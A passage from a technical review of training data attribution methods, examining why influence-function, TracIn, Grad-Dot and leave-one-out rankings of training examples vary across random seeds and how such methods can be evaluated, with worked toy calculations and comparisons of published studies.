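This probably explains why some averages exceed 0.5. A sound test gives an average of 0.5 for pure noise and less if some of the influence is real. For LOO influence on CIFAR-10, the averages were between 0.54 and 0.69 at all six training-set sizes tested with new initializations, so the test seems to have overestimated the noise. This can't explain the averages of 0.575 for influence functions and 0.587 for Grad-Dot, since these methods use only one model at a time. Those averages may be due to chance, because all 250,000 pairs share the same ten runs.

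*LoRIF* (2026) used a better design to measure LOO influence on GPT2-small, a small language model. For each of 50 seeds, the researchers trained one model on all the data and 50 models on all but one example each, for a total of 2,550 training runs. All the models for a given seed shared their initialization, data order and batches.

The high p-values in the 2023 experiment show that changing the seed usually affects the test loss much more than removing one example does, but not that the effect of the removal varies from seed to seed. The 2021 experiment is better evidence for that, because Karthikeyan and Søgaard kept the initial parameters fixed when they removed an example and still found almost no agreement between LOO scores from different runs.

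### Consistent signs and consistent rankings

A t-test against zero also measures something different from a correlation between rankings. Grad-Cos had a mean p-value of 0.003 on MNIST with new initializations, but Nguyen and colleagues call it overconfident because LOO influence was much less certain. If the signs of the scores mostly follow the labels, as they probably did in the 2021 experiment, almost every mean score will differ clearly from zero, even if the order within each class is random.

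In 2023, influence functions and Grad-Dot had nearly the same p-values everywhere, and their scores were strongly correlated apart from the sign convention. In the 2021 experiment, influence functions were far less stable than Grad-Dot. Heavy damping would produce the similarity seen in 2023. If damping was the cause, the 2023 results for influence functions mostly measure Grad-Dot a second time and don't confirm the near-zero agreement from 2021.

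Some pairs had p-values below 0.05, and Nguyen and colleagues recommend trusting influence scores only for such "low-noise" pairs. The experiments with convolutional networks produced some, but they were practically absent for the transformer. The label is misleading because a p-value depends on the number of runs as well as on the noise. If a score's mean is 0.3 standard deviations above zero, ten independent runs would typically give a p-value of about 0.37, and 100 runs about 0.003. In both cases, if the scores are normally distributed, a single run has a 38% chance of giving the wrong sign.

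With the formula they used, a mean of only 0.04 standard deviations is enough to pass, even though almost half of the individual comparisons then have the wrong sign. Their introduction describes a much stricter criterion, which requires the standard deviation to be far below the average size of the influence. This stricter criterion would be a better guide for someone who has only one trained model.

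None of the methods' mean scores correlated with mean LOO influence. Among the low-noise pairs the correlation was higher but still weak. The standard deviations agreed better, and pairs with highly variable LOO influence tended to have variable scores under influence functions and Grad-Dot. A user could perhaps find the unstable pairs without LOO retraining by repeating one of these less compute-intensive estimates over several runs. But the agreement could also arise because some test images have large losses and gradients, which would raise every standard deviation regardless of the training image.

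### Swapping two training images

*f-INE* includes a simple demonstration with existing methods. The researchers trained a small fully connected network twice on part of MNIST, changing only the order of the first two images of class 1. They then scored the images with influence functions, TracIn and TRAK, a later method that compares compressed gradients and averages over several models. The first image scored high when it came early in training and much lower when it came later.

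In the toy model, A scored higher in the later position, but A and B move the parameters in opposite directions. Two images of the same class mostly move them in the same direction, so the first removes much of the loss and leaves less for the second to remove. This is a natural explanation for the effect of order on the ideal form of TracIn. It is more surprising that such a small change visibly affected methods that use only saved parameters.

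The researchers also selected a set of influential examples in each of several runs and measured the agreement between the sets using Jaccard similarity, the number of examples in both sets divided by the number in at least one. All three existing methods had low consistency. But Jaccard similarity gives lower values than the overlap measure in the 2021 experiment. If two sets of 100 examples share 60, the overlap is 60% but the Jaccard similarity is only $60/140$, or 0.43. The choice of measure could therefore explain part of the contrast between "low" consistency here and the 57% to 68% overlap for the steadier methods in 2021.

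### High agreement in a model for tables

Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026), in *From Behavior to Provenance*, report much higher agreement. They studied NanoTabPFN, a small model that classifies rows of a table from a few labelled rows supplied with it. It learned to do this from 5,000 synthetic tasks, each a small classification problem of its own. The researchers ranked these tasks by their influence on the model's behaviour across real datasets, of which they used 22, and computed the Spearman correlation between rankings from different variants of the model:

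| Method | Individual tasks | Groups of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| TracIn | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| TRAK | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Representation similarity | 0.70 | 0.72 |

Representation similarity compares the model's internal features for two inputs instead of their gradients. Its agreement of 0.70 is weak evidence of its accuracy. When the researchers removed the 10% of tasks that it ranked highest and retrained the model, performance fell less than when they removed random tasks.

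The program that generated the tasks recorded how it made each one, for example whether it deleted values or added a misleading shortcut, and the groups are based on these features. A group's score is the average over all its tasks. Bouadi and colleagues expected runs to agree more on groups than on individual tasks, because two runs might rely on different but interchangeable tasks, and the results support this expectation.

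However, the gain is surprisingly small. If the noise is independent from task to task, averaging over hundreds of tasks should remove nearly all of it. Either the groups differ very little in their average influence, or the noise affects whole groups at once, in which case grouping can't remove it.

It is also unclear how much the compared models differed, because the paper calls them "seed and checkpoint variants" without saying how many there were of each. Two checkpoints from one run share an initialization and most of their training, so they should agree better than two separate runs. The 0.85 for influence functions is therefore not directly comparable with the near-zero correlation from 2021, which came from separate runs. The paper's introduction also gives overall figures of 0.82 for individual tasks and 0.86 for groups, but doesn't explain how they relate to the figures for each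 method.

### Text classifiers and fine-tuned language models

For text, *SCARV* (2026) measured how well rankings from different seeds agreed, mainly using logistic regression, a classifier with a single layer of weights, on weighted word counts. Rankings by a TracIn-style score had an average Spearman correlation of 0.956 on a sentiment task with added near-duplicates, 0.900 on recognizing paraphrases and 0.879 on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Ranking the training examples by their loss, which serves similar purposes but isn't an influence method, gave lower correlations of 0.604, 0.809 and 0.334 on the same tasks.

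The loss for logistic regression with the usual penalty on large weights has a single minimum, so runs on the same data would give identical scores if training went on for long enough. The differences must come from stopping earlier or from changes to the data. *SCARV* mentions random resampling of the training set as one source of instability. The same instability appeared in fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, so it isn't limited to simple classifiers.

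*f-INE* includes one measurement on a much larger language model, Llama-3.1-8B, which has eight billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned it three times on a set of instructions, some of them biased, and scored the instructions with their own method and with LESS, a version of TracIn for language models. For each instruction, they divided the standard deviation of the three scores by the absolute value of their mean. Averaged over the dataset, this ratio was 64% lower for their method than for LESS.

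This ratio is a poor measure of whether two rankings agree. It becomes very large when the mean score is close to zero, and most training examples probably have little influence on any particular behaviour. It also falls if a method shifts all its scores away from zero, even if their order is no more stable. The new method may have a similar effect, because it computes several estimates for each example and keeps the one with the largest magnitude. The 64% reduction therefore can't be converted into a rank correlation or an overlap for either method.

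### Pretraining

Repeating a language model's pretraining is expensive, but *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) released 45 new runs for researchers to compare. They cover five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine new seeds for each size. The seed determines both the initialization and the data order. The runs generally developed in very similar ways, with a few outliers.

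*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* used some of these runs to compare text domains. It gives a text a high score if a training step on that text moves the parameters closer to where the run eventually ended, so the measure involves no test example. Literary texts were relatively more prominent among high-scoring texts early in training, and texts about science and technology became more prominent later. This pattern appeared across seeds, except in one 410-million-parameter run that van der Wal and colleagues had already identified as an outlier with sudden jumps in its loss.

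The method may partly explain why data order mattered somewhat more than initialization. The researchers sampled the texts for each stage from the data the model was processing at that stage, so changing the data order also changed which texts they scored. Some of the extra variation may come from this. That would also make the result easier to reconcile with that of Nguyen and colleagues, who found that initialization was the greater source of noise.

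*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces components inside a language model back to the training examples that shaped them and reports "highly consistent" rankings across seeds. The stated aim was to test robustness to incidental randomness in the pipeline, which could come from sampling or scoring the examples as well as from training the model. If the model was not retrained for each seed, high agreement would show only that the calculation is repeatable.

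Influence rankings may agree better in larger models. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the word probabilities of language models that differed only in their seed. During training, the models first became more alike, then diverged sharply and slowly converged again. Larger models converged faster in this last phase, and the smaller ones never did. Frequent words and function words, such as "the" and "of", converged more reliably than rare words and content words.

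If influence scores follow the same pattern, they should be more stable for large models and common words. That is a big assumption, because the small image networks in the 2021 experiment made nearly the same predictions in every run, yet their leave-one-out (LOO) scores differed almost completely between runs.

*Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) compares influence scores between models of different sizes and, according to its title, finds that data influences models consistently across scale. Two models of different sizes can't share an initialization, so agreement between them would also suggest some robustness to the seed. The researchers compared image rankings separately for each test image, but their language scores estimate a training example's influence on overall benchmark performance. The language rankings could therefore agree well even if rankings for individual answers did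 not.

### Why the results differ so much

This difference between a single prediction and overall performance may explain much of the range. For influence functions, TracIn and Grad-Dot, a training example's score for the average of several test losses is exactly the average of its scores for each loss. Averaging keeps what the separate scores share, such as high values for training examples that are useful for every prediction, and cancels much of the noise.

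Averaging scores over many test datasets can make them much more consistent between runs. Suppose a fifth of the variance in the scores for any one test dataset comes from a component that is the same for all test datasets and in every run, and the rest is independent noise. For a single dataset, the scores from two runs then have a correlation of 0.2. Averaging over 22 datasets, the number in the tabular study, reduces the noise variance from 0.8 to 0.036 and raises the correlation to $0.2/0.236$, or 0.85. The actual gain would probably be smaller, because all the scores depend on the same trained model and so the noise is probably not independent between datasets. Even so, a model's rankings for overall performance could be quite stable when its rankings for single predictions are mostly noise.

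The size of the training unit being scored also affects stability. The image experiments scored single images, while the tabular study scored whole tasks, using the gradient averaged over each task, and the pretraining study compared domains containing many texts. Larger units have more influence to measure, and their scores average out some of the noise.

Differences in the models and data also contribute, but the published results don't separate their effects. A fine-tuned model starts every run from the same pretrained parameters, which removes one source of variation but also leaves less for each example to change. The training loss in logistic regression has only one minimum. The convolutional network that Nguyen and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 correctly classified 99% of its training images but only 38% of its test images, and a network that has mostly memorized its training data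 can be wrong about a test image in many different ways.

To find out whether large language models are more stable, researchers would have to score individual training examples for individual predictions in several pretraining runs and compare the rankings. They could do this without new pretraining by using the PolyPythias models, which have up to 410 million parameters.

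## Why do the scores change?

A neural network's loss has many low points, and which one a training run reaches depends partly on chance. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) lists three sources of this randomness: the initial parameters, the order of the batches, and dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of the network at each training step. Different low points have different parameters and usually different gradients, which most attribution methods use to compute their scores.

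### Networks with the same predictions can have different gradients

Two runs can be equally accurate and still have learned different rules. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), changing the initialization or data order changed accuracy on unfamiliar data but not on data like the training data. The two factors mattered about equally, although the comparison used only three seeds for each. If two networks rely on different patterns, they may also depend on different training examples, in which case their influence scores should differ.

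But scores can also change between two networks that compute exactly the same function. Take a tiny network with four parameters and the output

$$f(x) = a_1b_1x_1 + a_2b_2x_2.$$

The network's training set contains the inputs $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ twice each, once with label 1.1 and once with label 0.9. With the loss $\tfrac12(f-y)^2$, the best fit has $a_1b_1=1$ and $a_2b_2=1$. Suppose one run ends with $a_1=2$, $b_1=0.5$ and $a_2=b_2=1$, and another ends with $a_1=b_1=1$, $a_2=2$ and $b_2=0.5$. Both networks output $x_1+x_2$ for every input.

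For two inputs $x$ and $x'$, the product of the output gradients is

$$\nabla f(x)\cdot\nabla f(x') = (a_1^2+b_1^2)\,x_1x_1' + (a_2^2+b_2^2)\,x_2x_2'.$$

Suppose the training examples are P = $(1,0)$ and Q = $(0,1)$, both with label 1.1, and the test example is $(1,1)$ with label 2.1. The output is 0.1 too low on all three. Grad-Dot multiplies the product above by the training and test errors, so in the first run P scores $0.01\times4.25=0.0425$ and Q scores $0.01\times2=0.02$. In the second run the scores are swapped, so the ranking reverses even though both runs make the same predictions.

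Training doesn't necessarily correct an imbalance in the random starting parameters. With very small steps, gradient descent keeps $a_1^2-b_1^2$ at its initial value, so the imbalance lasts until the end. Weight decay, the penalty on large weights, would gradually remove it. *TLXML* (2025), which applies influence functions to models that learn how to learn new tasks, describes the general case. When a network has enough parameters, its minima form a connected surface, and where a run stops on that surface depends on the initial conditions and the learning algorithm.

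(Not every difference in parameters matters. Swapping two hidden units together with all their connections changes the list of parameters but leaves every one of these products the same.)

Influence functions give stable scores in this example. In the first run, the curvature of the training loss is 2.125 along P's gradient and 1 along Q's. Dividing by the curvature gives $0.0425/2.125=0.02$ for P and $0.02/1=0.02$ for Q, and the second run gives the same two scores. The inverse Hessian cancels exactly the difference that made the Grad-Dot scores misleading. In the 2021 experiment, however, influence functions were among the least stable methods.

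### How influence functions magnify small differences

The trouble comes from gradients that have a small component along a nearly flat direction. If $g_j$ and $g_j'$ are the components of the training and test gradients along the $j$-th direction of curvature, $h_j$ is the curvature in that direction and $\lambda$ is the damping, then

$$I_{\mathrm{IF}} = \sum_j \frac{g_j\,g_j'}{h_j+\lambda}.$$

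Suppose there are only two directions, a steep one with curvature 1 and a flat one with curvature 0.001, and the damping is 0.01. The gradient product is 0.5 in the steep direction in both runs. In the flat direction it is +0.01 in the first run and −0.01 in the second. Grad-Dot just adds the two products, so it moves from 0.51 to 0.49. The influence scores are

$$\frac{0.5}{1.01}+\frac{0.01}{0.011}\approx 1.40 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.5}{1.01}-\frac{0.01}{0.011}\approx -0.41.$$

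A training example that looked clearly helpful now looks harmful because the formula multiplies the flat component by about 91 and the steep one by about 1. Negative curvature can also flip a score, but it isn't the cause here because both curvatures are positive.

Real networks can have many nearly flat directions. Suppose the steep product is identical in both runs and varies between training examples with a standard deviation of 0.5, and each of 1,000 flat directions adds an independent product with a standard deviation of 0.01. The correlation between the two runs is then about 0.71 for Grad-Dot and 0.0003 for influence functions. These numbers are invented, but Karthikeyan and Søgaard measured a similar contrast on MNIST, 0.759 against 0.008.

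*TLXML* proposes a pseudo-inverse, which drops the perfectly flat directions. Using heavy damping or a modified inverse to suppress directions with a little curvature would remove signal as well as noise. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues split the influence-function calculation by level of curvature and found the low-curvature components essential for good estimates. This makes sense, because removing an example can move the parameters farthest in these directions, so they account for much of the real effect and much of the variation between runs.

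The damping constant controls this compromise, and its best value differs between models. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that raising the constant from 0.0001 to 0.01 in one setting tripled the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which measures how well influence scores predict the outputs of models retrained on random subsets of the data. Two methods that compress gradients also became more sensitive to damping when they kept more dimensions. The paper's explanation is that keeping more dimensions brings the matrix to be inverted closer to having no inverse.

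The algorithm for the inverse can have a similar effect. Large networks have too many parameters for an exact inverse, so researchers often approximate it in many small steps. For a direction with damped curvature $c=h+\lambda$, the factor after $k$ steps of size $\alpha$ is

$$\frac{1-(1-\alpha c)^k}{c}.$$

After 100 steps of size 0.5 in the example above, the factor for the steep direction has converged, but the factor for the flat direction has reached only 38.5 of its final 90.9. The scores from the two runs are then 0.88 and 0.11 instead of 1.40 and −0.41. Stopping early therefore brings the scores closer together but makes the calculation less accurate.

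Approximation can't explain the 2021 result, though, because Karthikeyan and Søgaard inverted the exact Hessian. They also observed that small changes in the damping changed the scores "a lot". That comparison needs no retraining, so the inverse itself is sensitive to small changes even when the trained model stays the same.

The assumption of a convex loss may not fully explain why influence functions fail, although it is a common explanation. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula from the training process without assuming convexity. Even when the formula is justified for a non-convex loss, it can give very different values at two different low points of the loss.

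### Depth, width and weight decay

In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) looked for the network properties that make influence functions fail. They measured agreement with retraining rather than agreement between runs, so "fragile" means something different here from "unstable" in the 2021 study.

Their most controlled experiment used Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers with four measurements each, and fully connected networks small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. They trained each network for 60,000 steps, then removed training examples one at a time, each time training for another 7,500 steps from the finished parameters. For the test flower with the highest loss, they compared the predicted and measured effects of the top sixth of the training examples.

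The Spearman correlation was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.508 without it. Widening a network with one hidden layer from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and a network with eight layers also did considerably worse than shallow ones. In deeper networks, raising weight decay from 0.03 to 0.075 improved the correlation from 0.47 to 0.72 and reduced the curvature.

Weight decay leads to a different trained network, and its penalty also adds the same amount of curvature in every direction, much as damping does. Without weight decay, the Hessian had no inverse, so Basu and colleagues added damping of 0.001. Karthikeyan and Søgaard cite Basu and colleagues' paper for the effect of damping, but its Iris comparison used only that value. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement would have come from heavier damping alone.

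The benefit of weight decay was also less consistent in larger networks. For the hardest CIFAR-10 test image, an 18-layer network had a Spearman correlation of 0.42 with weight decay and 0.69 without it. On MNIST, the correlation with weight decay fell from 0.87 for a network with 2,600 parameters to 0.22 for one with 50 layers. Each of these figures comes from one test image and 40 training images. The correlation depends heavily on the test image, ranging from 0.38 to 0.92 in another MNIST experiment.

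Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris experiment 50 times and found no significant effect of depth or width. They attributed the discrepancy to the earlier paper's lack of statistical tests. The largest curvature rose with network size, as Basu and colleagues had found, but the accuracy of the influence functions didn't fall with it, so the largest curvature is a doubtful explanation for the errors. It also gets the smallest weight in the inverse Hessian, so it couldn't produce the magnification described above.

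Epifano and colleagues didn't repeat the experiment exactly. They computed influence from the last layer only, retrained only that layer, and used damping of 0.01. If the layers below stay fixed, the usual classification loss is a convex function of the last layer's weights, however deep the network is, which removes most of the difficulty that depth was expected to cause. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they too found that the correlation fell sharply in networks with more parameters. So the two papers disagree about very small networks and mostly agree about larger ones.

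Epifano and colleagues suspect that the checks are at fault rather than the influence functions. When they continued training an MNIST network without one example, the test loss jumped sharply, which suggested that the network had left its original low point. They also object to the Spearman correlation, because it was about 0.85 both when the predicted effects matched the measured ones and when they were far off. The first objection matters more to a user who needs only a ranking, since a rank correlation isn't supposed to measure whether the sizes are right.

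Neither paper directly shows whether two runs produce the same ranking. In an appendix, Basu and colleagues varied the initialization of two small MNIST networks, and the correlation between the influence estimates and the effects measured by retraining varied little. But each retraining started from the finished network of the same run, so influence functions could predict the effects well in every run even if the effects differed between runs.

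Karthikeyan and Søgaard (2021) trained their networks with weight decay and still found almost no agreement between the influence-function scores from different runs. Weight decay may help influence functions match the results of retraining, but it isn't enough to make their rankings repeatable.

Scores also depend on exactly when training stops if the network is still changing at that point. Basu and colleagues came across this on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million training photographs. After removing one image, they continued training for two passes through the data, and the measured effects were very noisy. They then continued training for two passes *without removing anything*. Accuracy hardly changed, but the loss on one test image fell by 0.679, and on another it rose by 0.066. Changes like these can easily be larger than the effect of one image in 1.2 million.

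### Why the data order changes ideal TracIn scores

The ideal form of TracIn has no inverse Hessian to magnify small differences between runs. But an example's score still depends on when the example is used in training, because there is usually more loss to reduce in early steps.

Suppose a model has one parameter $\theta$, which starts at 0, and trains on the loss $\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$ with a step size of 0.5. Two training examples, A and B, are identical to each other and to the test example.

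| Step | $\theta$ before | $\theta$ after | Loss before | Loss after | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| Second example | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.031 | 0.094 |

If training example A comes first, its influence score is four times that of example B. If B comes first, the ranking reverses. The final parameter is 0.75 in both cases, so reaching a different minimum of the loss can't explain the reversal.

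Although A and B are identical, their random order in the first pass determines which ranks higher, even if the data is reshuffled on each pass. Only 0.031 of the original loss of 0.5 remains after the first pass, so even if B came first in every later pass, it would finish with a total of about 0.119, against 0.381 for A.

The checkpoint form avoids this problem. A and B have the same gradient at any value of $\theta$, so they contribute the same term at every checkpoint. For example, at $\theta=0.75$ their gradient is −0.25, and each contributes $0.5\times0.25^2\approx0.031$. Their sums over checkpoints are therefore equal, whichever example came first.

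The scores also depend on which checkpoints are used. Pruthi and colleagues deliberately mislabelled some CIFAR-10 images, then tried to find them by ranking the training images by self-influence at three checkpoints from one run. The 30th checkpoint ranked more mislabelled deer and frogs near the top, and the 150th ranked more mislabelled trucks there. They think the network learned the classes at different times. If a different data order changed when a network learned each class, different images would rank highly at the same numbered checkpoint.

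### Features, errors and gradient lengths

The scores of Representer Point Selection, Grad-Dot and Grad-Cos depend on the features the network has learned by the end of training. One network might have similar features for two letters because they have the same slant, while another network's features might depend more on the thickness of the strokes. The similarity $f_i^\top f'$ then differs between the runs, and so does the ranking.

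Except for Grad-Cos, the scores also depend on the remaining error on each training image. Suppose that one run gives two training images a 99% and a 98% probability of belonging to their correct class, and the next run gives them 98% and 99%. The errors are 0.01 and 0.02 in the first run and 0.02 and 0.01 in the second. If the two images have features equally similar to those of the test image, their representer values differ by a factor of two in each run, and their ranking reverses in the second. The same happens with Grad-Dot for the last layer. Near-perfect classifiers, such as those in the 2021 experiment, are especially prone to this because a very small change in probability can be a large relative change in error.

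Pruthi and colleagues warn that scores from the final model alone can be noisy because the loss gradients are tiny once training has converged. In their MNIST experiment, a checkpoint from mid-training matched the step-by-step TracIn scores better than the last checkpoint did. This noise should affect Grad-Dot more than checkpoint TracIn, since Grad-Dot uses only the final parameters. The effect can't have been very large in the 2021 results, though, because the two methods had fairly similar top-10% overlaps.

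Grad-Cos ignores gradient lengths, so in a two-class network the swap from 99% and 98% to 98% and 99% would not change its scores if the direction of each image's gradient stayed the same.

The overall correlation between runs can be high despite all of these changes. Representer values, like Grad-Cos scores, tend to have one sign for training examples of the chosen class and the opposite sign for the rest. Because the labels are the same in every run, this split can keep the correlation high.

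The problem may go further for Representer Point Selection. Sui, Wu and Sanner (2021), in *Representer Point Selection via Local Jacobian Expansion for Post-hoc Classifier Explanation*, found that the method's explanations were nearly identical for all test examples that the network put in the same class. For four CIFAR-10 images, the method returned the same three training images in the same order. Two positive film reviews, one about a historical film and one about theological grace, also had the same top three training examples.

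Each score is $\alpha_i f_i^\top f'$, where only $f'$, the features of the test example, depends on the test example. Test examples in the same class tend to have similar features, so $f'$ doesn't change much between them. The weight $\alpha_i$ can vary much more between training examples. A training image with a weight of 0.5 outranks one with a weight of 0.1 unless the second is more than five times as similar to the test image. In a plot by Sui and colleagues for a task with horses and cars, the rankings closely followed the training term $\alpha_i f_i$.

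This makes the method's rankings more likely to agree between runs, because the same hard-to-fit images come first for every prediction in the class. Such a list could help someone clean a dataset, but it would explain very little about why the network made a particular prediction.

The representer values also depend on the strength of the penalty that the method adds when it fine-tunes the last layer. Sui and colleagues tried four strengths, from 0.00001 to 0.1, for one test image. None of the three training images ranked highest at the weakest setting appeared in the top three at any other setting. So two people who chose different strengths could get different explanations from the same trained network.

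Sui and colleagues propose a version that needs no such penalty and includes an inverse Hessian for the last layer. The top-ranked images differed between test examples and often matched those from influence functions. They stayed the same when the researchers changed the calculation's step size, but that test involved only one trained network. It isn't clear that the rankings would persist after retraining, especially because the inverse Hessian could bring back the sensitivity to flat directions.

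### The model's state and the other examples

Karthikeyan and Søgaard give two general reasons for the instability. They argue that a training example's influence on a test example depends on the current state of the model and on the rest of the training data, although researchers often treat it as fixed.

Ideal TracIn shows the first argument most clearly, because the drop in loss at each step depends on the parameters just before the step as well as on the example. With A and B, the credit was 0.375 for the step from $\theta=0$ and 0.094 for the step from $\theta=0.5$. Karthikeyan and Søgaard would therefore write influence as $I(z,z'\mid\theta_t)$, the influence of $z$ on $z'$ given the parameters $\theta_t$. A score from one run covers only the parameter values reached in that run.

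They also point out that a test example's influence scores should change if a new run changes the prediction on that example. This explains only part of what they found, because their networks made the same prediction on most test images.

Leave-one-out (LOO) influence also depends on the model's state during training. Removing an example changes every state after the point where training would first have used it. The other examples then act on different parameter values, and the final change in test loss includes these indirect effects.

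Batching can make this worse. If each batch holds ten images and the programmer removes the third image but keeps the rest in order, the eleventh image moves into the first batch and every later image moves up one place, so nearly all the batches have different contents. Karthikeyan and Søgaard's definition of LOO influence specifies the same initialization, but not that the other examples stay in their original batches. Some of the noise in their LOO scores could come from this change in the batches.

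Their second argument concerns redundancy. They draw two classes of points separated by a decision boundary, with two triangles of one class close together near the boundary. Removing one triangle changes almost nothing, as with near-identical copies of an example, but removing both changes the boundary completely. Each triangle has a LOO influence close to zero, but calling them uninfluential for that reason would be misleading.

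Suppose a classifier on a line puts its boundary halfway between the closest points of opposite classes, with a red point at −1 and green points at 1, 1.01 and 5. The boundary is at 0. Removing the green point at 1 moves it to 0.005. Removing the points at both 1 and 1.01 moves it to 2, which changes the prediction for a test point at 1.5 from green to red.

Redundancy among training examples involves no randomness and can occur even when the training problem is convex. It can't by itself explain why scores change between two runs, because both runs have the same redundant examples. But it can make other causes more important, since small random changes easily reorder leave-one-out (LOO) scores that are all close to zero.

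### Which causes have experiments isolated?

Karthikeyan and Søgaard changed one factor at a time and showed that initialization, data order and batch size can each change the scores. These experiments do not establish how changing a setting leads to a new ranking.

The effect of timing on ideal TracIn has the best support. With a new initialization on MNIST, the top-10% overlap was about 55% for the ideal form and 56% for the checkpoint form. With a new data order, it fell to 19% for the ideal form and rose to 79% for the checkpoint form. Timing is the obvious explanation for this difference. The comparison is imperfect, though, because only the ideal form requires a batch size of 1, so the networks may also have differed in batch size.

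It is also well established that influence functions are sensitive to damping within a single trained network. Nobody seems to have shown that flat directions cause the disagreement between networks, though the arithmetic is plausible. One could test this by training two networks and comparing their influence scores at several damping values. If flat directions are the cause, the agreement should rise steadily towards that of Grad-Dot as damping increases. The method that Wang, Nguyen and colleagues used to split scores by curvature would be a more direct test.

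For Representer Point Selection, Sui and colleagues showed that the training term dominates the ranking in the networks they examined. The idea that this makes the rankings stable across runs is still a conjecture. A researcher could test it by combining the weights $\alpha_i$ from one run with the feature similarities from another and seeing which of the two changes the ranking more.

The role of redundancy is the least certain. The triangles are an illustration, and the 2021 experiment didn't vary how many similar images the training set contained. Removing near-duplicates from MNIST and repeating the LOO comparison would be a reasonable first test, although it would take thousands more training runs.

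## What can the methods be judged against if retraining itself is noisy?

Researchers have usually judged attribution methods by removing a training example, retraining the model and checking whether the test loss changes as predicted. *dattri* (2024), a software library for comparing the methods, calls this test the leave-one-out (LOO) correlation, which is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and measured changes in the model's output. But removing one example out of a thousand may change the loss by less than a new random seed does, so a low correlation can mean that the method is wrong, that the measured changes are mostly noise, or both.

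Agreement between runs gives a rough limit on how well a method can predict the scores from a single run. Suppose each LOO score has one part that is the same in every run and another that varies at random. If the scores from two runs have a correlation of $r$, a method that predicted the shared part exactly would have a correlation of $\sqrt{r}$ with the scores from a single run. In the 2021 baseline, $r$ was 0.238 on MNIST and 0.004 on CoMNIST, so such a method would reach only about 0.49 and 0.06, compared with an average of 0 for random scores.

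A method can exceed this limit if it also predicts the part specific to one run. Influence functions might do this because they are computed from the parameters of the run they explain. A poor LOO correlation is therefore evidence against a method meant to describe one run, provided that retraining changes nothing except leaving out the example.

### The case against leave-one-out influence

Karthikeyan and Søgaard argue that leave-one-out (LOO) influence can't serve as a gold standard. Their most practical reason is that it depends on the seed, the data order and the batch size, so it gives no objective way to compare methods. Two researchers who test the same method on the same data could reach different verdicts if each retrains their own models.

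This is a good argument against LOO scores from a single run, but not against measuring LOO influence, because one can average a noisy measurement. *LoRIF* does this with 50 seeds for GPT2-small. It also turns off dropout and uses deterministic calculations, so that the missing example is as far as possible the only difference between two matched runs. It picks the 50 examples to remove at random before computing any scores, which avoids testing a method only on the examples it ranks highest. The drawback is the number of training runs, since 2,550 runs covered only 50 of the 1,024 training sequences and covering all of them would have taken 51,250.

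Karthikeyan and Søgaard also argue that defining influence by removal "only makes sense" for convex problems, where training has a single best solution. But researchers can still retrain a non-convex model without an example and measure the change in loss, although the result is not guaranteed to be the same for every seed.

Lastly, they argue that LOO influence relies on the assumption that the scores of all training examples add up to the total fall in test loss. This can't hold, because removing an example also changes the effect of every example used after it in training.

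Leave-one-out (LOO) influence scores don't add up across examples, but the definition doesn't require them to. Two near-identical copies of an example can each have almost no LOO influence, while removing both can have a large effect. Someone who plans to delete an example also wants to know its indirect effects on later training.

So the 2021 paper makes a strong case against single-run LOO scores and a weaker one against LOO influence in general.

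### Checks that need no retraining

Hanawa and colleagues tried to avoid the problem with three tests that a good explanation should pass regardless of what retraining would show. The tests were meant for explanations that support a model's prediction with a similar training example.

- In the model randomization test, they rank the training examples once with the trained network and once with an untrained one. The two rankings should have a correlation near zero, since an explanation that ignores the model can't explain it.
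- In the identical class test, the highest-ranked training example should belong to the class that the model predicted. "This is a cat because that dog looked similar" would make users distrust even a correct prediction.
- In the identical subclass test, they randomly merge the original classes into two new ones, for example cats and trucks against frogs and ships. They train a model on the merged classes, and the highest-ranked example for a cat should still be a cat.

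They averaged the results over image, text and tabular datasets:

| Method | Identical class test | Identical subclass test |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 37.2% | 30.9% |
| Grad-Dot | 70.1% | 40.3% |
| Grad-Cos | 99.6% | 75.3% |
| Distance between raw inputs | 61.5% | 64.4% |

Influence functions did worse on both tests than picking the training example with the most similar raw input, which involves no trained model. Influence functions and Grad-Dot repeatedly selected a few training examples with very large gradients, whatever the test example. Hanawa and colleagues recommend Grad-Cos, the only method that did well on all three tests. They didn't test TracIn or Representer Point Selection.

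Karthikeyan and Søgaard call these checks misleading. They also discuss an identical instance test, in which the test example is a copy of a training example and that training example should rank first. They attribute this test to Hanawa and colleagues, but it isn't one of the three tests in Hanawa and colleagues' published paper.

Karthikeyan and Søgaard object that a model's prediction may be due to other training examples. If the classifier on a line now has a red point at −1 and green points at 1 and 5, its boundary is at 0, halfway between the closest red and green points. When the test example is a copy of the green point at 5, removing the original changes nothing, but removing the green point at 1 moves the boundary to 2, much closer to the test example. The point at 1 is clearly more influential, so a method that correctly ranked it first would fail the test. They think the test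 is valid only for a model that memorizes all its training examples.

One objection to the identical class test is that a model also learns about one class from examples of the other. Suppose nearly all the cats in a set of photographs are indoors and nearly all the dogs are outdoors. The model could learn to ignore the background from a single photograph of a dog on a sofa. For a test photograph of a cat in a garden, that dog might be the most helpful training example.

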